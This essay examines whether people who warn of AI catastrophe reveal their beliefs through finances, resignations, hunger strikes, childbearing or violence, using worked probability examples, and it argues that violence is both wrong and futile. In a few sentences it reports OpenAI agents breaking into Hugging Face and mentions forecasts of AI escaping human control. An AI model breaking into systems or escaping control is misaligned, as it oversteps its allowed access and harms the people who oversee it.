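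Put buyers usually lose a lot more than 5%. In *Understanding Index Option Returns*, Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2007) found that one-month S&P 500 puts that paid out after a fall of more than 6% lost their buyers an average of 57% of the premium each month between August 1987 and June 2005. An earlier study they cite put the loss at 95% a month for puts requiring a deeper fall. According to CXO Advisory, which summarises investment research, buyers of puts set at the current market price would have needed a crash like that of October 1987 1.3 times a year to break even. An advocate who buys one-month puts also gets only a twelfth of her 0.25% with each put, which is worth about 0.4% of the premium if the put pays out 20 times.

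These averages depend heavily on the period. The puts that lost 57% a month over the whole sample gained 67% a month between October 2000 and February 2003, when the dot-com boom was collapsing. An average loss also doesn't prove that puts are overpriced, because shares tend to rise, and somebody who bets against them should expect to lose even at a fair price. Broadie and colleagues simulated a market in which volatility varied but investors paid nothing extra for protection against it. In about a quarter of the simulated histories, the puts did even worse than the real ones. Chambers, Foy and colleagues (2014), in *Index Option Returns*, made similar comparisons but could generally reject the standard models as an explanation for the losses. They concluded that buyers of crash protection may be paying a significant extra charge. If the price is fair, the advocate at least gets good value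 from puts as protection against ordinary crashes.

The type of put matters too. *Sizing the Risk* (2025) finds that sellers earned the best returns for their risk on far out-of-the-money options very close to expiry, so buyers should probably avoid those. Longer contracts can be sold early, which is an advantage for their owner. The asset manager Newfound Research (2020) expects long-dated, deep out-of-the-money puts to gain a lot of value in a large, rapid fall, because traders will then pay more for any protection. But sellers of long-dated puts have also done well. CXO Advisory reports that from 1996 to mid-2013 sellers of one-year index puts made an average of 14.2% on the capital they set aside, although their worst results wiped out essentially all of it.

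None of these figures gives the average loss on the yearly puts in the example. If it is 30% of the premium, the payoff an advocate expects from an AI crash has to be worth at least 30% of the premium for the purchase to break even. The table assumes that a market crash comes before half of the possible catastrophes. The last column shows the value of the same chance if a dollar is four times as useful in an AI crisis as it is today.

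| Credence in catastrophe | Extra chance of a payout each year | Worth, as a share of the premium | Worth if crisis dollars count four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 20 years | 0.25% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% over 20 years | 1.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 10% over 5 years | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% over 5 years | 5% | 100% | 400% |

On these numbers, an advocate who gives catastrophe a 10% chance over 20 years can reject Cowen's suggestion to buy puts without being inconsistent. At 50% over 20 years the decision is close, and at 50% over five years the puts are a bargain. Someone who holds that last view, expects the market to crash before the catastrophe, and owns no puts should be able to explain why.

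The last column could apply to a campaigner who thinks politicians will listen only after a disaster and wants cash ready for that moment. But a dollar could also be worth less than usual in the crisis. If the catastrophe follows the crash within weeks, she may have no time to spend the money usefully.

She might also expect serious AI accidents that never lead to extinction, which would raise the chance of a payout. Most would have to be far worse than the ones forecasters usually ask about to produce one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks an event causing $100 billion of damage is more likely than not by 2050, but that loss is well under 1% of the value of American shares and would not halve the market by itself.

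Cowen is right that she loses nothing if the world ends suddenly, but she does lose money if it doesn't end. If she spends $10,000 a year for 20 years, receives no payouts, and could otherwise have earned a real return of 3%, she will start retirement about $269,000 poorer. If payouts from ordinary crashes return 70% of what she spends, the cost falls to about $81,000.

### Volatility funds and other hedges

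In 2024 Cowen also suggested betting on volatility. The usual measure is the VIX, which is calculated from option prices and tracks how much traders expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month. Investors can't buy the VIX itself, but they can buy funds that hold VIX futures. In calm periods these funds lose money steadily because they keep replacing expiring contracts with more expensive ones. One medium-term fund lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, its price rose only to where it had been about three and a half years earlier. Someone who correctly expected a disaster but bought the fund even earlier than that would still have lost money.

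An ideal hedge for a risk with no known date would cost little each year, last for 20 years and pay a lot in a crisis, but no ordinary exchange sells one. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, suggests asking a bank to design one. He says a bank would happily create an "AI Collapse Linked Note" for a few million dollars. Krishnan at first agreed with Cowen, and he thinks anyone who expects a catastrophe that isn't almost instant should at least keep renewing long-dated puts. But he changed his mind about advocates who say they can't predict the path or the date. He thinks they can bet on very little, though he complains that their belief can't be disproved.

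Advocates who fear something more specific have more ways to bet on it. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, more than doubled in price in the six months before the Hindustan Times article, as worries about AI-enabled hacking grew. The article also suggests buying contracts that pay out if regional banks default, on the theory that smaller firms are easier to hack. Ordinary insurance is harder to find. This year a body that writes standard insurance policies released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and several big insurers have asked regulators to let them do the same.

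These trades pay if AI causes a great deal of crime, so they suit an advocate who expects that to happen before any catastrophe. But CrowdStrike already trades at nearly 200 times the next year's forecast earnings, so its price reflects a lot of fear.

### Holding AI shares

Many advocates have done the opposite of what Cowen asks and bought shares in Nvidia. They reason that before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, it will be powerful enough to make somebody a fortune. The shares may also protect them if they lose their jobs to AI, since the companies whose AI replaces them should be doing well. For campaigners, money may also be most useful if AI advances quickly, and in that case AI shares will probably have risen.

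Concentrating on one industry is expensive, though, because when two investments have the same average yearly return, the one with bigger swings grows more slowly. A 50% loss, for example, takes a 100% gain to repair. Volatility lowers the yearly growth rate by roughly half its square, so an AI portfolio with volatility of 30% grows about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than a broad one with the same average return and volatility of 15%. To accept that cost without a higher expected return, a campaigner needs to think that money will be much more useful in a future where AI advances fast.

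The essay "The end times portfolio is long", which Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts in part, works out whether expecting doom is a reason to own fewer shares of any kind. In its model it isn't. The best share of a portfolio to hold in shares depends on how much more they earn than safe bonds, how risky they are and how much the investor dislikes risk. In the simplest standard version, that share is

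(expected return on shares − return on safe bonds) / (*γ* × volatility²)

where γ again measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If shares earn 4 points more than bonds, volatility is 18% and γ is 2, she should hold about 62% of her portfolio in shares. Her credence in extinction doesn't appear in the formula, since extinction would make her shares and bonds equally worthless. It affects how much she saves, but not what she buys with the savings.

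This result assumes that share prices don't fall before the catastrophe, which Cowen disputes, but adding his crash doesn't change it very much. Suppose the advocate who gives catastrophe a 50% chance over 20 years thinks a crash would come first in half of those cases, which adds a 1.25% chance each year that the market halves. Her expected return falls by about 0.6 percentage points, her risk rises a little, and her best holding of shares drops from 62% to just under half. She would expect shares to do worse than bonds, and so have reason to short them, only if she put the yearly chance of such a crash above 8%. Advocates who believe their warnings may therefore have good reason to own somewhat fewer shares than other people, but very few have reason to be short.

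Cowen gives advocates no credit for shares they already own. He calls these "easy bets", since people can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. He is right to discount them as evidence that a person fears extinction, since AI enthusiasts own Nvidia too. But his rule is too broad if it covers every long position, because someone who buys CrowdStrike today pays a high price for a share whose value depends partly on AI being dangerous.

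### The Icarus curve

Liron Shapira stays invested because he expects what he calls the "Icarus curve". He told the investors' podcast in July that AI will be "the best thing that's ever happened to the economy" until it stops following human instructions. On this forecast, share prices would climb almost to the end, and put options would expire worthless year after year. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview with the podcaster Peter Clarke, he says he doesn't see how betting against the US economy follows from his view. He spends somewhat more now than he otherwise would, but still saves in case he needs to retire.

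In the same interview he gives about a 40% chance that by the early 2030s AI will have escaped human control and either killed everyone or destroyed almost all the value of the future. If that means within six years, and half of these catastrophes followed a market crash, Cowen's puts would have an extra 3.3% chance of paying out each year. That would make them worth an extra 67% of the premium to him, more than enough to offset an ordinary loss of 30%. If only one in ten catastrophes followed a crash, the puts would be worth an extra 13%, which is too little to offset the loss, and he should not buy them.

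Shapira's refusal therefore depends on his being fairly confident in the curve. AI profits could plausibly rise for years before a takeover, but it is less clear that no accident, war or government shutdown would interrupt the rise, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. He also sees a 10% chance that AI will improve itself suddenly and enormously within the next year or two. If that led to a catastrophe, investors might have no time to react, so a put would be no use to him then either.

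### Must other people be persuaded first?

Apart from his advice about puts, Cowen claims that advocates who expect no early fall in prices are predicting that they will persuade nobody else. He asks what the advocate knows now that twenty more years of evidence could not teach anybody else. In August he put this question to a person on Twitter who had said that AIs will already control all the infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that this person was a human who was already worried.

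He is right about that remark, and right that advocates should expect to persuade some people. Many of them campaign full-time, which would be pointless if they expected to persuade no one. But persuading people would not necessarily lower share prices, for two reasons.

An investor can accept the warning and keep her shares. If she thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making companies much richer, she may even buy more. Worry about AI has spread without a crash. Jacob Coxon's resignation became a national story in September, and around the start of October the S&P 500 still traded at about 20 times the next year's expected earnings. Steady prices may mean only that people who are persuaded see no reason to sell, whereas Cowen treats them as a sign that nobody is being persuaded.

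The second gap concerns how much evidence will arrive in time. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is deadly, and an investor thinks there is a 10% chance. They agree that a deadly AI would cause an alarming incident beforehand 60% of the time, and that a safe one would cause a similar incident 20% of the time. If an incident happens, the investor's estimate should rise to 25%. If none happens, it should fall to about 5%. The advocate puts the chance of an incident at 40%, so on average she expects the investor to end up at about 13%. Cowen is right that she should expect the investor to move towards her on average, but the move is small, and she thinks it more likely that no incident happens and the investor becomes less worried.

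Someone can also know about a danger in general without expecting warning of the particular event. A geologist can be sure that a fault will slip without knowing which day. Cowen asks how somebody who expects a sudden and secret end can be so well informed about it today. An advocate can answer that her reasons come from how AI companies train their systems, whereas the warning she doesn't expect to get would be about what one system is planning. Cowen calls the position absurd but grants that it isn't self-contradictory in the narrow sense. However, the geologist's neighbours do buy earthquake insurance, so this answer doesn't explain why decades of argument would leave everybody else unmoved.

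An episode in February 2026 supports part of Cowen's case. Citrini Research published an essay that imagined AI pushing US unemployment above 10% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 falling 38% from its peak. Citrini called this a scenario, not a forecast, but the essay helped to move share prices within days. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names it as one catalyst of a sell-off.

But Cowen himself called the essay "incorrect right off the bat", as quoted in the Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). If an essay he considers poor economics can move the market, an argument's failure to move it is weak evidence that the argument is poor. The essay also described a scenario in which investors lose money but survive, which gave them a reason to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*, complains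 that people in finance treat such losses as the extreme risks of AI and set aside the possibility that everyone dies.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for many years before 2020, but share prices barely reflected the risk. The Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January, yet the S&P 500 kept rising to a record on 19 February. It then fell by about a third in less than five weeks. The scientist Alex Washburne writes in *Investing in the AI Future* that he shorted the market that February because he had forecast that the pandemic would become obvious in crowded cities by March or April.

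By his account, Washburne did what Cowen recommends, seeing the danger slightly before other investors and profiting while it was still spreading. But he acted on a forecast for the next two months, and somebody with only the general warning would have had to buy puts for years. If the market fell by a third and she used the put in the earlier example at the bottom, she would receive less than four times the premium, so one payout would not cover four years of premiums. Prices had also recovered by August, so she could have missed the payout by waiting.

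The market's calm before February 2020 did not show that the epidemiologists were wrong. If investors had put the chance of a pandemic at 2% a year and expected it to cut share prices by a third, the expected loss would have been about 0.7% a year, too little to notice among the market's daily movements. An AI crash with a yearly chance of 0.25% would be even harder to see in prices, so we would expect Cowen to find "zero support" there whether or not such a risk exists.

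Nuclear war is a closer comparison to extinction, because many investors would not live to collect their winnings. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American share prices fell by only a few per cent, although President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Investors may have thought war much less likely than he did, and the peaceful outcome doesn't show who was right. But they also had little reason to sell for fear of a war that might kill them, since if they died, cash would be no more use to them than shares.

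## Demands to quit, sacrifice or use force

An advocate who takes Cowen's advice spends a few thousand dollars a year on put options. Other challengers ask for much more. They say that anyone who believed the warning would quit her job at an AI company, refuse to have children, go on hunger strike or even attack the people building AI. These challengers assume, but rarely state, that such acts would make a catastrophe less likely. Emptying a pension fails the decision rule as a precaution because it makes no AI safer. Leaving an AI company might make AI safer, so the challenge has more force against the company's staff than against an ordinary saver.

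### People who build what they warn of

Unlike an outsider who keeps her pension, somebody who trains AI models and owns shares in the company that sells them adds to the danger he describes, profits from it, and imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. It infers that the public would probably vote to end the whole project. The public was indeed never asked, but the inference goes too far, because people can worry about a technology without wanting to ban it.

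The philosopher and historian Émile Torres made the critics' case in 2024, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, yet he invested early in DeepMind and later put $25 million into Anthropic. Shane Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk signed a letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced a new AI company. Torres also criticizes Yudkowsky, who has never run such a company but co-founded a conference where Demis Hassabis spoke before asking the investor Peter Thiel for money. Thiel gave DeepMind $1.85 million. Torres thinks that without the people warning about AGI, there would probably be no race to build it.

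The companies usually answer that leaving the field to less careful rivals would be worse. Geoffrey Hinton made the same argument about countries when he explained why he had not signed the 2023 letter. "If people in America stop, people in China wouldn't," he said, according to Fortune (2023). Jacob Coxon likewise says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to do it themselves.

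A made-up example illustrates when this answer holds. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of being the first to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it wins and 30% if a rival does. With the company in the race, the overall risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 30%, or 27%. If it drops out, a rival is certain to win and the risk is 30%, so staying lowers the risk by 3 percentage points. But one more strong competitor also makes the others hurry. If rushing adds more than 3 points to the risk whoever wins, the company should have stayed out.

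Nobody has measured either effect, and the people estimating them have a financial interest in one conclusion. Any company can also claim to be the careful one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to build AI more safely, and OpenAI now has another strong rival. The case for taking part was probably weakest in the early days. DeepMind had few competitors in 2010, so an investor who turned it down might have delayed the race. Today many companies are bidding for the same chips and researchers, so if one of them quit, it would leave a much smaller gap.

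Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, doubts the companies' motives. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Burry called this "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He argues that a company which calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and that a slowdown would protect the big American companies from Chinese and open-source developers, who are catching up.

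He is right about the motive, and it makes the executives' warnings weaker evidence than the same words from somebody with nothing to sell. But people can profit from a warning that they believe. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, years before OpenAI had a product to advertise. Burry's suspicion also applies best to a slowdown that rivals agree on. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to the others, so he and Torres could not easily call its decision self-serving.

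Some critics ask customers to act too. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport welcomes Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Cancelling one $200-a-month subscription would not noticeably slow either company. But someone who warns of catastrophe would give up very little by cancelling, so she should have a reason to keep paying, such as needing to know what the latest models can do.

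### What a resignation can achieve

When a researcher resigns over safety, the company loses their work, but that usually matters less than what they may tell the public. Even Yudkowsky grants in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that researchers who say somebody else would take their place are right, "whether or not you consider it an excuse".

The demand to quit is also much easier to defend for some jobs than for others. It is easier to defend for Coxon's old job, in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, because his work made models more capable. Evan Hubinger works on making them safe. If he left, Anthropic might well build the same models with a weaker safety team. He has said publicly that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits,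 Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports. An advocate could take that as a reason for Hubinger to stay and help, or as a reason for him to stop lending the company his reputation.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused so that he could speak freely. He thought refusing would cost his family at least 85% of its wealth, and he admitted that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

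Some readers of Kokotajlo's account thanked him, and one considered raising money to replace part of the loss. A more sceptical reader said they would be shocked if OpenAI really took vested shares from anybody. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman then said the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo did not have to give his up.

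The sceptical reader was right about the outcome, but Kokotajlo did not know it when he refused. His refusal is evidence of his beliefs because of what he expected to lose. It also led OpenAI to say it would stop enforcing the ban on criticism, which let other former employees speak more freely, but it did not stop the company's work on AI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI* lists Kokotajlo among seven safety researchers who left the company within about six months. Another of the seven, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic, as did Coxon after leaving OpenAI, and such moves transfer talent from one competitor to another.

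Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) puts his time at Anthropic at three years, but that total includes his time at OpenAI.

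Press coverage treated Coxon's forfeited shares as a sign of sincerity. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with people who left earlier, after staying for years and cashing out. A sceptic could point out that his OpenAI shares might rise if the public came to see AI as immensely powerful, but he has also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably hurt those shares. A better objection is that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and then told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals. He seems to object to entering the race at all, and to the corners he expects companies to cut as the pressure grows.

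Coxon's resignation had far more effect as testimony than as lost labour. The post announcing it had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Shapira says the "Coxon moment" reached the floor of Congress within weeks. Robert Wright, talking to Shapira, attributed most of the change in mood to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Both events influenced the same debate, so it is hard to say how much the resignation achieved alone. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 drew much less attention, and an employee thinking of quitting today can't count on timing as good as Coxon's.

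### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop its race towards more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The London strikes ended within about three weeks and Reichstadter's lasted about a month, but neither company stopped developing AI.

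A hunger strike can lower the risk from AI only if it persuades somebody else to act. The chance of that is small, and the striker risks lasting harm and gives up weeks of other campaigning. An advocate can decide that a strike isn't worth this without doubting her own warning.

Trazzi chose his demand well. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop as well. A company that races only because its rivals would carry on without it should find that promise easy to make, since it would never have to stop alone. A company that refuses probably has other reasons for racing. Hassabis backed a slower pace a year later, but Tom's Guide connects the new debate with Coxon's resignation and recent security incidents, so the strikes probably didn't prompt him to do so.

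Three people risked their health for their beliefs by going on strike, but the challengers either did not notice or were not impressed. Only six months later, Ball made his claim that no advocate had changed their life. In April 2026 a critic on X declared that the advocates had "no beliefs worth dying or killing for", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

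### Having children

Refusing to have children doesn't make AI safer, so a challenger who demands it has to appeal to the child's interests. They might say that nobody who expected the world to end would bring a child into it.

The strength of this challenge depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the chance is 10% over ten years and the hazard rate stays constant, a baby born today has about an 83% chance of reaching 18, ignoring ordinary dangers. For most of history, close to half of all children died before they grew up, and few people think their parents wronged them by having them. At the 99% Bloom's professor gave, the baby would have only a 10% chance of reaching its fifth birthday. Many people would hesitate to have a child at those odds, and the professor would owe the challenger a reason for having one.

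Someone who expects an AI catastrophe might still have a child, because even a short life can be a good one. In his 2023 advice to worried readers, Mowshowitz tells them to go ahead and have children, and says he would much rather exist for a while than not at all. Someone who rejects that view disagrees with him about ethics, and can't infer from his family what he expects AI to do.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

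On 10 April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly thrown a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reports that he had recently written that he feared AI would lead to human extinction. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at his court appearance on 8 July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and new details of his mental health emerged.

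The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack. It said the man had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and taken no other part in its work, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). When he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

Commentators with very different aims then argued that the warnings, if believed, justify force. Mowshowitz collects posts from people who consider the danger small and who told advocates to act on their convictions. Some concluded that the advocates do not believe what they say. Others called them cowards, a charge that is compatible with sincere belief. *It’s going to get ugly on the AI front*, a blog post hostile to the AI companies, quotes an article's claim that force would be rational for anyone who believed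 the executives' own talk of extinction. The blogger considers talk of superintelligence nonsense, but agrees that the executives should be held responsible for the result.

A third group wanted the warnings to stop. John Alioto, an AI engineer, told Shapira that Yudkowsky's violent rhetoric had helped create the moment. Shapira answered that advocates do act as if the risk is urgent, but that this does not include calling for lawless violence. If talk of extinction were itself incitement, Altman would be guilty too. Platformer points out that some of the same language appears in the post in which Altman asked people to calm down.

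The demand to use force is more dangerous than the others. An advocate shamed into cashing in her pension mainly harms herself, but an unstable believer persuaded that sincerity requires violence may kill other people. Mowshowitz also sees a trap in the demand, because an advocate who supports violence is a menace others must stop, while one who opposes it supposedly has no real convictions and can be ignored.

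### Why advocates reject force

Most advocates who replied said that violence is wrong. Yudkowsky agrees, but bases his case on the practical argument that violence could not prevent the catastrophe. He hopes this argument will also reach readers who are not moved by morality.

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so driving a company out of one city or country protects nobody if another can do the same work elsewhere. No single researcher or executive is essential either. If Hassabis decided to shut down DeepMind, Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace him. By contrast, a climate campaigner who prevents one coal-fired power station leaves the planet slightly cooler, so her gains grow roughly in line with her efforts. Yudkowsky thinks that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everybody's death a little.

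He therefore wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. An attack makes the treaty harder to get, because it frightens the public and the politicians whose support the treaty needs. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't treat cancer, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis. "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones," Soares said after the attack.

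If violence does set back the treaty, it does more expected harm when the stakes are higher. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% with a treaty and 50% without one, and that the treaty has a 20% chance of succeeding. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50%, or 42%. If an attack cuts the treaty's chances to 19%, the overall risk rises to 42.4%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is about 33 million more expected deaths, in addition to any harm from the attack itself. In the decision rule, *A* is then negative, so a greater credence in catastrophe without a treaty increases the expected harm.

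Some challengers say Yudkowsky already accepts violence, because his proposed treaty would allow an airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed. He replies that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. A government that knows the rule can avoid a strike by not building the data centre, much as a taxpayer can stay out of prison by paying taxes. One reader objected that states can also be capricious and violent. That is a reason to write and enforce the treaty carefully, but it does not make private attacks any more useful.

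His claim that violence harms a cause has less support than his claim that it would not stop AI. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones do not work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another suspected that successful movements hide their violence afterwards and that researchers are reluctant to publish results that favour violence. The size of the setback in the example is therefore a guess, but even without a setback, an attack would not reduce the danger.

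Arguing that violence would fail leaves people wondering what advocates would do if it worked. Mowshowitz says it would be immoral even then. He thinks advocates dwell on its futility because nearly everybody already agrees that it is wrong, and he objects to critics who treat that emphasis as an admission that advocates would use violence if it worked. There is good reason not to let the moral rule depend on anybody's estimate of the stakes. Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts have threatened people who oppose AI, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. If believing that millions of lives were at stake gave a person the right to attack, those enthusiasts would have that right too.

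## What inaction shows about belief, and what belief shows about truth

If an advocate doesn't do what a challenger demands, whatever the act, the challenger infers that she doesn't believe her warning (step 4 of the argument), and sometimes that the warning is false (step 5). Step 4 can be reasonable, because inaction is evidence of disbelief when most people who believed the warning would have acted. Step 5 is a much weaker inference, even when the challenger is right about step 4.

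### How much a pension reveals

The four-step argument assumes that everyone who believes X does Y. In practice some believers act and others don't, so the challenger has to estimate how many sincere advocates would keep ordinary savings, and how many insincere ones would. (An advocate is sincere here if she really holds the credence she states.)

Suppose a listener is 80% confident that an advocate is sincere, and expects 80% of sincere advocates and 95% of insincere ones to keep ordinary savings. Of 1,000 advocates like her, 800 would be sincere, and 640 of those would have ordinary savings. So would 190 of the 200 insincere ones. Since 640 of the 830 advocates with ordinary savings would be sincere, learning that she has ordinary savings lowers his confidence to about 77%.

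If only 10% of sincere advocates would keep ordinary savings, there would be 80 sincere savers and still 190 insincere ones. Learning about the same pension would lower his confidence that she is sincere to 80/270, or about 30%. The table adds two more cases and gives his confidence if he learns instead that she has stopped saving.

| Sincere advocates who would keep ordinary savings | His confidence if she has them | His confidence if she has stopped saving |
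|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 77% | 94% |
| 50% | 68% | 98% |
| 10% | 30% | 99% |

Which row applies depends on what the advocate claims. Someone who shares Adam Gleave's estimate of 15% over several decades has reason to save only slightly less than other people, so nearly all sincere people with his view would have what looks like an ordinary pension. The bottom row is closer to the case of Bloom's professor. A challenger who applies the bottom row to every advocate, as Ball in effect did, will call many sincere people insincere.

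In the second row, the listener learns much more from an advocate who has stopped saving than from one who hasn't. Giving up a pension is a costly signal because few insincere people would do it to support a pose. Keeping one is weak evidence of insincerity because most sincere people keep theirs too.

Challengers often list several omissions together: the advocate has a pension, holds shares, has no debt, refuses to bet and owns no put options. All five will be true of somebody who dislikes financial risk or never gets round to changing her finances, so the fifth adds very little evidence to the first. Five separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the pension in the second row, would lower the listener's confidence from 80% to 63%, but these five should lower it less.

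### How people behave when they expect to die

The 80% and the 10% are guesses, and the savings formula can't replace them. It shows what a perfectly consistent person would do, but the listener needs to know what sincere people actually do, including those who are forgetful or frightened.

People who learn that they have a fatal illness spend more on medical care and moderately change what they give away, invest and spend. But research on spending before death generally finds that the rest of their economic behaviour changes surprisingly little. Some economists have built models of this in which people resist fully accepting that they will die, and so keep to their usual habits.

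The comparison with extinction is imperfect, since a dying patient may be too ill to travel or may be saving for her heirs. The studies in Malawi also found that people respond to some news about how long they will live. So the research on fatal illness gives no exact figure for the table, but it makes the bottom row look too harsh. If habit, denial or love of a worried spouse would lead half of all sincere people to keep their pensions even when they were nearly certain of dying within ten years, the listener's confidence in Bloom's professor should fall to 68%, not 30%.

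### The experiment with Harold Camping's followers

Economists have also tested people who expected the whole world to end. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

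Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) reasoned in *The Economics of Faith* that money would be worthless to a believer after 21 May, whether or not she was in heaven. On two Sundays earlier that month, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study and offered his followers $5 immediately or a larger sum in four weeks. They made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco for comparison. Adventists also expect a day of judgment, but their church teaches that nobody can know the date.

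Each participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum she would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If they counted, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. The participant received a post-dated cheque for the sum on the ball if she had circled it, and a $5 cheque she could cash immediately if she had not. She had no reason to misstate her preferences, because her answers could not change which ball came out.

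Someone who didn't mind waiting and gave the prophecy a 50% chance would want at least $10 in four weeks instead of $5 now, because she would expect only a 50% chance of being able to use the later payment. At 80%, she would want at least $25. Someone who had joined for companionship and did not believe the date would choose much as the Adventists did.

The median Adventist wanted $7. Of the 23 followers analysed, 22 refused every sum below $500. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, these 22 must have thought there was at most a 7/500 chance that the money would be any use, so their credence in the prophecy was at least 98.6%. The remaining follower wanted $200, which by the same calculation gives a credence of 96.5%. The vast majority of followers also said in the questionnaire that they were certain.

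The design addresses several other explanations. The followers chose in private, so they were not performing for one another. The Adventists accepted the same post-dated cheques from strangers, which suggests that distrust of the cheques does not explain the followers' refusals. Refusing also meant giving up money. For about half the participants, the choices counted only if four coins all came up heads, a 6% chance. For the others, the choices depended on a single coin, and a follower who turned down everything gave up about $37 on average. The researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions.

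With only 23 followers, though, they could easily have missed a modest one. About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, and some members refused because the game looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath. Those members were probably the stricter believers, so their absence probably didn't exaggerate the result. The size of the top prize is a more serious limit, because university ethics rules prohibited larger sums and nobody knows how many followers would have turned down $5 million.

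*The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, says that such cults "really mean it, at least in the experimental context".

### From a dated prophecy to an undated risk

The experiment supports Bloom's question to the professor. People who were certain of a near date acted on it, even when no one was watching and the sum was small. But circling a box on a form takes much less resolve than closing a pension. Augenblick and colleagues mention news reports of followers who spent their savings or closed their businesses, and several participants told them of similar plans, but they did not measure how many followers did such things.

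For most people who warn of AI catastrophe, the Adventists are the better comparison. On average they put about a 40% chance on judgment day coming within their lifetimes, yet they asked for an ordinary sum, $7. These answers are consistent. If the 40% is spread over forty years, the chance for any particular four weeks is about 0.1%, which should add less than one cent to the $7. A challenger would therefore have been wrong to take the $7 as proof that they did not expect judgment day.

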